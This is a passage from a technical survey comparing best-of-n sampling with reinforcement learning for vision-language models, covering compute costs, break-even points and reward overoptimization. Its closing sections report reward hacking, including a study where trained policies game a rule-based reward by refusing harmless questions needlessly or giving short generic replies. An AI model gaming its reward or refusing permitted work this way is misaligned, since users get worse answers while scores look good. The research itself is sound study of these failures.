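| Reward model | AMBER hallucination, best-of-8 | AMBER hallucination, PPO | LLaVA-Bench, best-of-8 | LLaVA-Bench, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
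| RoVRM | 23.9 | 23.4 | 82.0 | 78.3 |
| No data selection | 25.1 | 32.2 | 80.6 | 75.2 |
| No caption phase | 24.9 | 28.2 | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| No text phase | 26.7 | 35.0 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Text, captions and images mixed in one phase | 31.1 | 38.5 | 74.1 | 68.0 |
| Images only | 29.0 | 29.1 | 73.6 | 72.8 |

On AMBER, PPO was much more sensitive to these changes than best-of-8. Leaving out the text phase raised the hallucination rate by 2.8 points with best-of-8 and by 11.6 with PPO. With a reward model trained on all the data in one phase, best-of-8 still lowered the rate below the base policy's 37.1 percent, but PPO raised it slightly above that. Training the reward model without image pairs also hurt PPO more than it hurt best-of-8.

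The pattern is different on LLaVA-Bench, where leaving out the text phase lowered best-of-8's score by 10.7 points and PPO's by only 5.3. The image-only reward model doesn't fit the explanation well either. It should have the worst margins, but PPO's hallucination rate with it was almost the same as best-of-8's, and lower than PPO's rate with several of the more elaborate reward models. These results probably reflect a good deal of variation between training runs.

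The experiments show that a weak reward model can hurt PPO more than best-of-n, but they don't show that margins are the cause, because nobody measured them. PPO also changes the answers being scored, and the reward model may score the new ones inaccurately even if its margins are accurate on the base policy's answers.

There is better evidence for a related claim, that reinforcement learning is slow when scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the rewards that a policy's answers to one prompt receive. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. They proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

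$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

if other factors stay the same. In the caption example, the variance is 0.61 under the base policy. If the scores were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0, 1 and 2, it would be 0.0061, and this lower limit on training time would be about 4.6 times as high. Best-of-4 would return the same captions as before.

A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can therefore be worse for reinforcement learning than one that makes mistakes but separates their scores clearly. Razin and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on text models with up to eight billion parameters. In some cases, training on a substitute reward model even worked better than training on the true reward, because it spread the scores further apart. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one VLM may give another little to learn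 from.

This supports the view that margins matter, but mostly for the speed of training. It also doesn't transfer directly to RoVRM, because Wang, Gan and colleagues rescaled each reward using the mean and variance of the last 1,000 rewards. If a reward model's scores are uniformly too close together, this rescaling spreads them out. It helps little if the scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt but very little between answers to the same prompt. That could easily happen, since Bradley–Terry training leaves the level of the scores for each prompt undetermined.

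Accurate margins are also difficult to get from preference pairs because, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues note, a label records which answer people prefer but not by how much. A pair whose rejected answer invents one detail may get the same label as a pair whose rejected answer is completely wrong. A reward model can learn some differences in how strong preferences are from how often annotators agree, but not if each pair has only one label.

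### Selecting from a policy that has already been trained

Developers can also combine the two techniques by training a policy with reinforcement learning and then applying best-of-*n* sampling to its answers. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, using the same reward model for both steps.

The reward model is built on InternLM-XComposer2.5, an open VLM with seven billion parameters that accepts images and video. Its reward head uses the average of all the tokens' hidden states instead of only the last token's. The image encoder and the projector were frozen during training. The training data combined public preference pairs with new ones. In each new pair, the preferred answer was a demonstration from the VLM's fine-tuning data, and the rejected answer was a weaker one that the VLM had generated. GPT-4o judged which answers were weaker for general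 questions and documents, and programs checked answers in mathematics and instruction following. The reward model scored a macro average of 70.0 on VL-RewardBench.

Zang and colleagues also removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to treat length as quality. They then used PPO to train the original VLM against this reward model, mostly on prompts for open conversation and instruction following. After training, they sampled four answers from the policy and used the same reward model to choose the best one. To test the length filter, they trained another policy with a reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs.

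| Policy | Average tokens per answer | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT-Bench | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | – | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| After PPO | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| After PPO, best-of-4 | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |
| After PPO without the length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

PPO nearly doubled the score on WildVision. Yang and colleagues gained only 5.6 points with GRPO, but their policy started from 54.6, so it had less room to improve. Zang and colleagues had also trained the reward model on votes from the WildVision site, the source of the benchmark's prompts. The gains on the other three tests, which don't share this advantage, were smaller but still clear.

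Some of the change was in presentation. When a user asked how to make a room full of books look more professional, the original policy gave eight suggestions of a sentence or two each. The trained policy gave nine headings with bullet points under most of them. Other abilities changed little. The MMMU score rose from 42.9 to 44.1, while MathVista fell from 63.7 to 63.4 and accuracy on questions about charts fell from 82.2 to 80.5 percent.

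The last row shows how much longer answers raise the AI judges' scores. Without the length filter, the policy's answers were 32 percent longer and scored higher on all four tests. On MIA-Bench, removing the filter added 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.3 points from best-of-4. On MM-Vet v2, it added more than best-of-4 did. Gains of this size can therefore come from wordiness alone. Zang and colleagues kept the filter because they thought the extra details made the answers worse for users.

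Longer answers probably don't explain the gains from best-of-4, however. The selected answers were only nine tokens longer on average, about 3 percent, yet on three of the four tests scores rose at least as much as they did with 87 extra tokens. The reward model may still have selected for other features that AI judges score highly, such as headings, and the experiment had no human judges to check for this.

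The gain from adding best-of-4 shows that the trained policy's answers still differed in quality, at least as AI judges measure it, and that the reward model's scores reflected those differences. It doesn't show that PPO had failed. If reinforcement learning on the three captions had produced exactly the same probabilities as best-of-4, choosing the best of four captions from the trained policy would be equivalent to choosing the best of 16 from the base policy. The average reward would rise from 1.53 to 1.97, and the divergence from 0.56 to 1.47 nats. Stacking the techniques makes high-reward answers even more likely, so it should raise the reward for any policy that doesn't already give its best answer every time.

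These results also don't show which technique gains more. PPO added 37.1 points on WildVision and best-of-4 added 3.1, but best-of-4 started from a much better policy. Zang and colleagues don't report best-of-4 on the policy before PPO, which a direct comparison would need. If that score had been in the seventies, the main benefit of PPO would have been to avoid the extra sampling, whereas a score of 45 would have meant that PPO trained the policy to write answers that could hardly have been obtained by selection.

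*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison for a related task, writing code that draws a picture. The researchers recorded the best score among *n* samples at several points during reinforcement learning. Training raised the score at every *n*, but the advantage shrank as *n* grew. Extending the trend, they estimated that an early version of the policy would need between one million and 100 million samples to match the later ones. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found that 100 to 1,000 samples were enough to cancel the benefit of training.

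The estimate for graphics is rough because it extends a straight line far beyond the number of samples drawn. These curves also use the best score among the samples, which assumes a selector that never makes a mistake. Even so, the two tasks differ greatly. In the mathematics experiments, the untrained policy could already find the right answers with moderate sampling, and training made them more frequent. In the graphics experiments, training raised scores to a level that sampling alone would rarely reach. Open-ended answers about images could resemble either case, and running best-of-*n* on the policy before and after training would show which.

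## What each technique costs

Developers pay for reinforcement learning mostly before deployment and for best-of-*n* sampling with every request.

### Encoding, generating and scoring

A VLM first encodes the image and the prompt, processing all their tokens together, and keeps the intermediate results in memory. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the stored results instead of processing the image again. In best-of-*n* sampling, all *n* answers can share these results, so the model needs to encode the image only once for generation. It must still generate *n* answers instead of one, and the answers must then be scored.

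A standard scalar reward model usually reads the image or video and the prompt again for every answer it scores. Suppose a video and its prompt take up 12,000 tokens and each answer takes up 300. Generating eight answers means processing 14,400 tokens if the video and prompt are processed only once, but scoring the answers separately means processing 98,400.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, Molmo2-4B's inputs averaged 2,636 tokens for images and 12,539 for videos, so repeated encoding matters more for video with that model. With Qwen3-VL-4B, images took more tokens than videos, averaging 4,896 against 2,180, because that model allows up to 16,384 tokens for an image but only 768 for each video frame. Higher resolution also slows inference. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that InternVL3.5-38B could serve 12.4 requests per second at a resolution of 448 pixels but only 1.5 at 1,344.

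A developer can avoid most of the repeated work on the image and prompt by storing the reward model's intermediate results for them, as the policy does, or by scoring all the answers in one pass. For four answers about a video, scoring them in one pass was nearly four times as fast as scoring them separately.

A judge that writes out its reasoning takes longer to run. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) timed several process reward models on worked solutions to visual problems. The last column shows how well each model distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

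| Reward model | Seconds per solution | Tokens written | Accuracy (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.41 | 10 | 62.2 |
| VRPRM, without reasoning | 0.55 | 35 | 65.5 |
| VRPRM, with reasoning | 2.12 | 242 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, not trained to judge steps | 5.47 | 854 | 42.5 |

With reasoning, scoring took nearly four times as long and was 3.7 points more accurate. At that speed, scoring eight solutions one after another would take 17 seconds. The extra time may still be justified. With best-of-8 sampling from InternVL2.5-8B, VRPRM, which uses reasoning, raised the average on six benchmarks from 36.9 to 58.7, while VisualPRM raised it to 43.0. The two models also differ in their base models and training data, so reasoning probably accounts for only part of that gap.

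When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of judgments grows quickly with the number of answers. Comparing every pair once takes 6 judgments for four answers, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Yang and colleagues tried showing the judge all four answers at once and asking for the best. GPT-5 did as well as it had with pairs, picking the right image answer 87.5 percent of the time instead of 87.1. R1-Reward, a model trained to compare two answers, fell from 58.8 to 40.0 percent.

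### Compute and waiting time

A server can generate the *n* answers in parallel, so users don't have to wait *n* times as long. But this hardly changes the total work, and Amini and colleagues note that the number of requests a server can handle still falls by a factor of *n*. Distilling best-of-*n* into the policy is meant to remove this extra work.

Parallel sampling also takes longer than generating one answer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons. The batch isn't finished until its longest answer is, and the longest of many answers tends to be longer than a typical one. On a busy server, some answers have to wait for a free slot. And the more answers a server generates at once, the longer each token can take.

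The wait feels longer than these delays suggest, because best-of-*n* answers can't be streamed. A chat service normally displays each word as the model writes it, but with best-of-*n* it can't choose an answer to display until the reward model has scored every candidate. At 50 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds to write. A policy trained by reinforcement learning shows its first words almost immediately, while a best-of-8 user waits at least six seconds, or nine if the longest candidate has 450 tokens, plus the scoring time.

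Critic-V is a related method in which a second model criticizes whole answers. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that it increased the response time of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 1.2 to 7.9 seconds, and that of the larger DeepSeek-VL2 from 3.9 to 23.5 seconds.

TITA steers the policy at every token. It multiplies the policy's probability for each possible next token by a small reward model's probability for that token, raised to a power that sets the strength of the guidance. Both models process each token once, so in its developers' tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B took only 1.4 seconds, and the service could stream the answer. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 37.1 percent to 10.5 percent with TITA and 18.1 percent with Critic-V.

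In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) select after each sentence rather than after the full response. The policy writes several candidates for the next sentence and continues from the one the reward model picks. A user could read the first sentence while the policy generates the second. However, the reward model must score more candidates. With 30 candidates per sentence, a five-sentence description needs 150 scores, compared with 30 for best-of-30.

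### What a training run costs

Reinforcement learning also generates and scores answers, but it does so before deployment, and it adds the cost of updating the weights.

The models used in reinforcement learning take up a lot of memory. With the widely used Adam optimizer, training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages, while a frozen model needs about 2. If PPO's four models each have seven billion parameters, the two being trained (the policy and the value model) need 112 GB each, and the two frozen ones (the reward model and the base policy) need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, not counting the intermediate results for each batch. GRPO has no value model, so it needs 140 GB.

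LoRA reduces the memory needed for training much further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it also removes the need for a second copy of the base policy, since switching off its added matrices restores the original model. Best-of-*n* needs only 28 GB for the weights of the policy and the reward model, but both must stay in memory for as long as the service runs. After reinforcement learning, the service no longer needs the reward model, so it only has to hold the 14 GB policy.

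Measured training compute varies widely. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports about 240 GPU-hours on H200s for one run with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 288 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a GRPO run on medical questions about images took 110 hours and cost $193. The run used eight A100s, but the cost was only $1.75 per hour, so the 110 hours are probably GPU time rather than elapsed time. The run processed 234 million input tokens and generated 73 million, so processing the images and prompts was a large part of the work even in training.

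Wang, Gao and colleagues report much higher figures for InternVL3.5-8B, along with what the extra hours achieved. Their scores are averages over seven reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Their reinforcement learning method, GSPO, is related to GRPO.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO, on fixed preference pairs | 300 | 56.3 |
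| GSPO, one round | 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two rounds | 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO gained 2.7 points using about a twentieth of the GPU time that GSPO needed to gain 3.7. A second round of GSPO took another 5,500 GPU hours and added less than one point, whereas running MPO first took 300 GPU hours and added three points.

Figures for reinforcement learning against a learned preference model are rarer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues list 16.4 hours for Sun and colleagues' Fact-RLHF on LLaVA-1.5-7B and about seven hours for each of two DPO-based methods. TITA's small reward model took 0.4 hours. For text models, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports PPO runs of 24 to 48 hours on four H100s, or 96 to 192 GPU-hours. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 730 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for training on fixed data. Part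 of the difference came from GPUs sitting idle when one model needed another's output.

The final training run may account for only a small part of the total cost. For *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), the final runs with two text models took 480 GPU-hours on H100s, while pilot and control runs took about 2,500. Failed runs also add to the cost, and two of Yang and colleagues' runs ended in reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends debugging the reward on an 8-billion-parameter model, for about $200, before training a 70-billion-parameter one. It estimates that the larger run would cost $9,600, assuming 10,000 steps on 64 A100s at $1.20 per GPU-hour.

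The price of human comparisons, such as the $3,000 for LLaVA-RLHF, doesn't favour either technique, because both need the reward model.

### When training pays for itself

The following calculation is an illustration with assumed costs. Let training cost as much as generating $T$ answers, and let scoring an answer cost a fraction $s$ of generating it. Best-of-*n* then costs $n(1+s)$ generations per request, while the trained policy costs one. Training becomes cheaper after

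$$Q = \frac{T}{n(1+s) - 1}$$

requests. If $T$ is 1,000,000 and scoring costs a quarter of a generation, best-of-8 costs ten generations per request, nine more than the trained policy. Training is cheaper after about 111,000 requests.

| *n* | Break-even, scoring at a quarter of a generation | Break-even, scoring at a full generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 667,000 | 333,000 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 143,000 |
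| 8 | 111,000 | 67,000 |
| 16 | 53,000 | 32,000 |
| 64 | 13,000 | 7,900 |

Doubling *n* roughly halves the break-even point, or slightly more than halves it when *n* is small.

A modest reinforcement learning run could plausibly take as much compute as generating a million answers. Yang and colleagues' policy generated about 200,000 answers during GRPO. If computing the base policy's probabilities for an answer takes as much compute as generating it, and the update takes three times as much, each training answer takes the compute of a little over five generations, or about 1.05 million generations for the run.

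Calculating from GPU-hours gives a wider range of break-even points. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per answer for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At that speed, a GPU that answers one request at a time produces 720,000 answers in 240 hours and 16.5 million in 5,500 hours, so best-of-8 would break even at 80,000 and 1.8 million requests. The true figures are probably higher, because real servers process many requests at once and produce more answers per hour. Tuning raises them further. If pilot runs increase the total cost of training sixfold, the break-even point of 111,000 requests rises to 667,000.

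Compute use also depends on how the reward model handles the image. In the video example, the trained policy processes 12,300 tokens to produce a single answer. Generating eight answers and scoring them separately takes 112,800 tokens, and the extra tokens equal 8.2 single answers. At that rate, training uses less compute overall after about 122,000 requests. Scoring all eight answers in one pass reduces the total to 28,800 tokens and raises the break-even point to about 745,000 requests. Token counts understate the GPU time needed for generation, which uses GPUs less efficiently than encoding does, but reducing the reward model's compute can still matter more than reducing *n*.

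The formula also assumes that training doesn't change the length of the answers. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, the models trained with reinforcement learning took about 30 hours to process the whole dataset, compared with five for models trained by supervised fine-tuning. If training made a policy's answers take six times as much compute, best-of-8 on the original policy would use only four generations more per request, and training would save compute overall only after 250,000 requests.

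### Sampling less when the answer is already good

A fixed *n* wastes samples on easy requests. *AdaBoN* (2025) instead draws a few answers to every prompt in a batch, then gives the remaining samples to the prompts where they should help most. Suppose a batch contains the motorcycle question, which the base policy answers correctly one time in twenty, and an easier question that it answers correctly 95 percent of the time. With 25 samples each, the chance of at least one correct answer is 72 percent for the motorcycle question and nearly 100 percent for the easier one. Giving the motorcycle question 48 samples and the easier one 2 raises the chance for the motorcycle question to 91 percent, while the chance for the easier one is still 99.8 percent.

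A method that needs a batch of prompts doesn't suit a chat service, which has to answer each request as it arrives. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each prompt separately, drawing answers one at a time and stopping when another is unlikely to be worth the compute. This saves the most samples but gives up parallel generation, so Jacobson and colleagues allow two batches of answers instead.

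After the first batch, they estimate the rank $u$ of the best answer so far, meaning the share of the policy's answers that score lower. The expected improvement in rank from $N$ more answers is

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

If the best answer has a rank of 0.60, generating eight more should raise the top rank by 0.29. At a rank of 0.95, the expected gain is only 0.009, which rarely justifies waiting for a second batch. The method also measures how long the first batch took. A slow batch suggests a busy server, so the method then requires a larger expected improvement before generating more answers.

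Jacobson and colleagues tested this on stored rewards from four text models. It matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10 percent fewer answers. With perfect knowledge of the ranks, it would have needed 25 percent fewer. Much of that saving is lost because it is hard to estimate a prompt's full range of answers from a few scores. Drawing one answer at a time with the same perfect knowledge would save almost half of the answers.

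When the cost included waiting time, the savings depended on how the server's processing time varied with batch size. If every batch took the same time regardless of size, the two-stage method saved almost nothing, because a second batch added a second full wait. If the time grew in proportion to batch size and waiting was weighted heavily, the method saved 28 percent of the combined cost. These delays were simulated, and the simulation assumed that the first batch's speed predicted the second's very well.

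Other methods reduce the computation spent on each answer. Speculative Rejection, which Jacobson and colleagues describe, scores unfinished answers and stops generating those that score poorly. This may suit image descriptions less well, because a description can be accurate until its last sentence mentions an object that isn't there. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small model to draft the candidates, which reduced latency by up to 28 percent on text reasoning tasks.

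### Access, changes and new base models

Best-of-*n* works even with a closed model, but reinforcement learning requires access to the weights or a company willing to run the training. TITA doesn't change the policy's weights, but it needs the probability of each possible next token, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

Selection also makes it easier to change the objective. Mañas and colleagues use one reward model that penalizes hallucinated objects and a second reward that counts how many of the image's objects a description mentions. The weight on each can change with every request. They tested several settings on AMBER with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 30 candidates per sentence.

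| Weight on avoiding hallucination | Descriptions with a hallucination | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, greedy decoding | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 25.4% | 60.8% |
| 0 | 65.0% | 64.3% |

Mañas and colleagues give the example of a user with impaired vision, who may want the first setting because a false detail could be harmful. Someone producing captions as training data might accept more errors for more detail. With ordinary reinforcement learning, each balance would need its own training run. But the user with impaired vision may also rely on a phone, which has little room for a reward model and would be slow to generate 30 candidates per sentence. A trained policy suits a phone better, even though its balance is fixed.

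Developers also have to repeat reinforcement learning when they adopt a new base model, so the training is worthwhile only if it breaks even before the next replacement. If a base model stays in use for six months, a break-even point of 111,000 requests means about 620 requests a day. A popular service easily exceeds that, but a small company's internal tool may not.

A developer can often reuse a reward model with a new policy without retraining it. Mañas and colleagues applied theirs to three different VLMs, and TITA's can guide policies with different tokenizers. The reward model may improve the new policy less, as happened when Gunjal and colleagues applied theirs to LLaVA, and the developer may need to collect new comparisons if the new policy makes different mistakes.

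## When the policy exploits the reward model

More samples or more training steps nearly always raise the reward model's score. They improve the answers only while the score reflects what people want, and beyond some point a higher score can mean a worse answer.

### How quality rises and then falls

Suppose a reward model ranks a VLM's answers correctly, except that the top 1 percent are worthless answers that exploit a weakness in it. Let the quality of every other answer equal its rank $u$, and let the quality of the worthless ones be zero. The average quality of a best-of-*n* answer is then

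$$\int_0^{0.99} t \cdot n t^{n-1}\, dt = \frac{n}{n+1} \cdot 0.99^{\,n+1}$$

| *n* | Average rank by score | Average quality | Chance of a worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 92% |

The score rises all the way down the table, but quality peaks at nine or ten samples. With 64 samples, quality falls almost to that of a single sample. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

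Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced such curves in text models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against the smaller models and watched the gold score, which first rose and then fell with both techniques. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

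$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the techniques and depend on the reward model, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty of the same name. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would be at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimize against them for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

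Reinforcement learning diverged from the starting policy far more than best-of-*n* did, both while the true reward was rising and while it was falling. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using divergence to compare how much two techniques have optimized against a reward model. Comparing them at equal divergence shows which raises the score more efficiently, but not which is closer to reward hacking. At equal reward model scores, the true reward curves were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

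Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the sum of true quality and noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality on average, however high the score. The earlier estimate of how much best-of-*n* improves true quality relied on a similar assumption. Quality can fall only if higher scores stop going with higher quality among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Their gold model was also a reward model with the same architecture as the others and may have shared some of their weaknesses, so quality as judged by people could start to fall earlier.

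Performance can peak at a small *n*. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and best-of-*n* got worse beyond 16 samples. In the paper's own tests, performance declined beyond 32 samples when the reward model had little training data. When Tu and colleagues used general VLMs as judges, results were already worse with 16 candidates than with 8.

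In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. They argue that as *n* grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This holds if quality rises and then falls along the reward model's ranking, as in the example above. If good and bad answers alternate along the ranking, quality can reverse more than once.

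### Rare exploits and common ones

Best-of-*n* can return only answers that the base policy already produces, and can make each at most *n* times as likely. Reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit that turns up only a few times during training. LLaVA-RLHF's policy generated about 256,000 answers in roughly 500 steps. An exploit that the base policy produces once in 10,000 answers would turn up about 26 times in such a run even if its probability stayed the same. Each update makes the exploit more likely, so later batches contain more of it.

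An exploit with a probability of one in a million would have only a 23 percent chance of appearing in that run. The policy can still reach it if intermediate steps also earn more reward. For example, a reward model that favours long answers usually scores a slightly longer answer slightly higher, so the policy can move in small steps to answers much longer than any the base policy would write. When Zang and colleagues left out their length filter, their policy wrote answers about a third longer.

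The limit on best-of-*n* gives little protection against faults that are already common. If one answer in twenty contains an invented detail that raises its reward score, 64 samples will almost certainly include such an answer.

### Reward models that ignore the image

A reward model for VLMs can fail by judging only the answer's text and ignoring the image. Such a model would give "The rider is a woman" the same score whether or not the image showed anyone on a motorcycle. Best-of-*n* would then select the most plausible-sounding reply, and reinforcement learning would teach the policy to write plausible details without checking them against the image.

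Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that ordinary training encourages this. They built reward models from InternVL2-8B, training each on one of three preference datasets and testing it on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4 percent on new pairs from the same dataset but 68.1 percent on the other datasets. The model trained on the POVID dataset got all of POVID's test pairs right but scored 47.8 percent on one of the other datasets, which is worse than guessing.

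They then removed the images. The table shows accuracy on new pairs from the same collection.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A model that never received an image did almost as well as one that always did, so the text alone must usually be enough to predict which answer people preferred. Length is one clue. The preferred answer is longer in 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's pairs but in only 31.5 percent of POVID's, so a rule about length learned from one dataset fails on the other. But the text-only models remained accurate even on test pairs balanced for length. POVID's developers made the rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into good ones, which often added details that the question hadn't asked for. A reward model can learn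 to penalize irrelevant detail whether or not it is true.

A reward model that is highly accurate without images may still use them when it has them. To test whether reward models do, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only version of each one, with the same starting weights and training pairs but no images. They then split test pairs from another collection by whether the text-only version got them right. The model with images was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the text-only version got wrong than on those it got right, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points. Some gap would appear anyway, since pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, but one this large suggests that both models relied on much the same features of the text.

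Their remedy trains the two models side by side and weights each pair in the main model's loss by

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's Bradley–Terry loss on the pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ the twin's. Suppose the main model's loss is 0.37. If the twin finds the pair easy and has a loss of 0.05, the weight is 0.12. If the twin ranks the pair wrongly and has a loss of 1.17, the weight is 0.76. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the text alone doesn't settle. Developers discard the twin after training, so scoring costs no more than before.

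Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent on the other collections and fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent on the same collection. Li, Wen and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. MMHal-V is MMHal-Bench with the image shown to the judge.

| Reward model's training data | Training method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
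|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | Reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | Reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | Reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. Without it, selecting from 64 answers sometimes gave worse results than not selecting, as with the RLHF-V model on MM-Vet. The choice of data mattered at least as much. On MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, the standard model trained on VLFeedback beat both reweighted models trained on the other collections. These tests all selected answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the reweighted models would remain reliable when reinforcement learning keeps adapting the policy to their weaknesses.

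### Hacking a rule-based reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of reward hacking in VLMs so far. Its rewards came from hand-written rules and, in one case, an AI judge. None were learned from human preferences, so the study shows how VLMs exploit a flawed score, but not how often learned reward models have such flaws.

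In the main task, the policy gets an image and a question and decides whether to answer or refuse. The simplest reward, which Yao and colleagues call outcome-only, depended on little more than whether the policy refused. On a risky question, a refusal earned 3 points and an answer lost 3. On a harmless question, an answer earned 1.5 and a refusal lost 1.5. If the policy can't distinguish risky questions from harmless ones, and a question is risky with probability $p$, refusing earns $4.5p - 1.5$ on average and answering earns $1.5 - 4.5p$. Refusing therefore has the higher average reward whenever the probability of risk exceeds one in three.

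The same reward deducted 0.01 points per word and added 0.1 for answers longer than five words. Under that formula, a helpful 100-word answer to a harmless question earns 0.60 points, while an uninformative six-word answer earns 1.54. The policy could raise its reward by refusing when in doubt and otherwise saying as little as possible.

Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on demonstrations, then trained them with GRPO on 649 questions. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged their answers to 320 other questions, using the image, a label for the question's risk and a reference answer. It counted an answer as reward hacking if, for example, the policy refused needlessly or gave a generic reply. It also graded each answer from 0 to 10 alongside the one the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

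Of the two further rewards, the answer-aware one gave credit for words shared with the reference answer. The evidence-aware one also gave credit for naming items on a list of what the image shows, and penalized words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. The table shows the share of answers that the judge counted as hacking.

| Policy | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, by keywords |
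|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but even at 32B, 54.9 percent of the answers after training with the outcome-only reward got a lower grade than the same model's answers before reinforcement learning, and the average grade fell by 0.64 points. With the answer-aware reward, the average grade rose at every size, though only by 0.01 points at 8B. But 26.4 percent of the 32B model's answers still got worse, as did 35 to 42 percent of the smaller models' answers.

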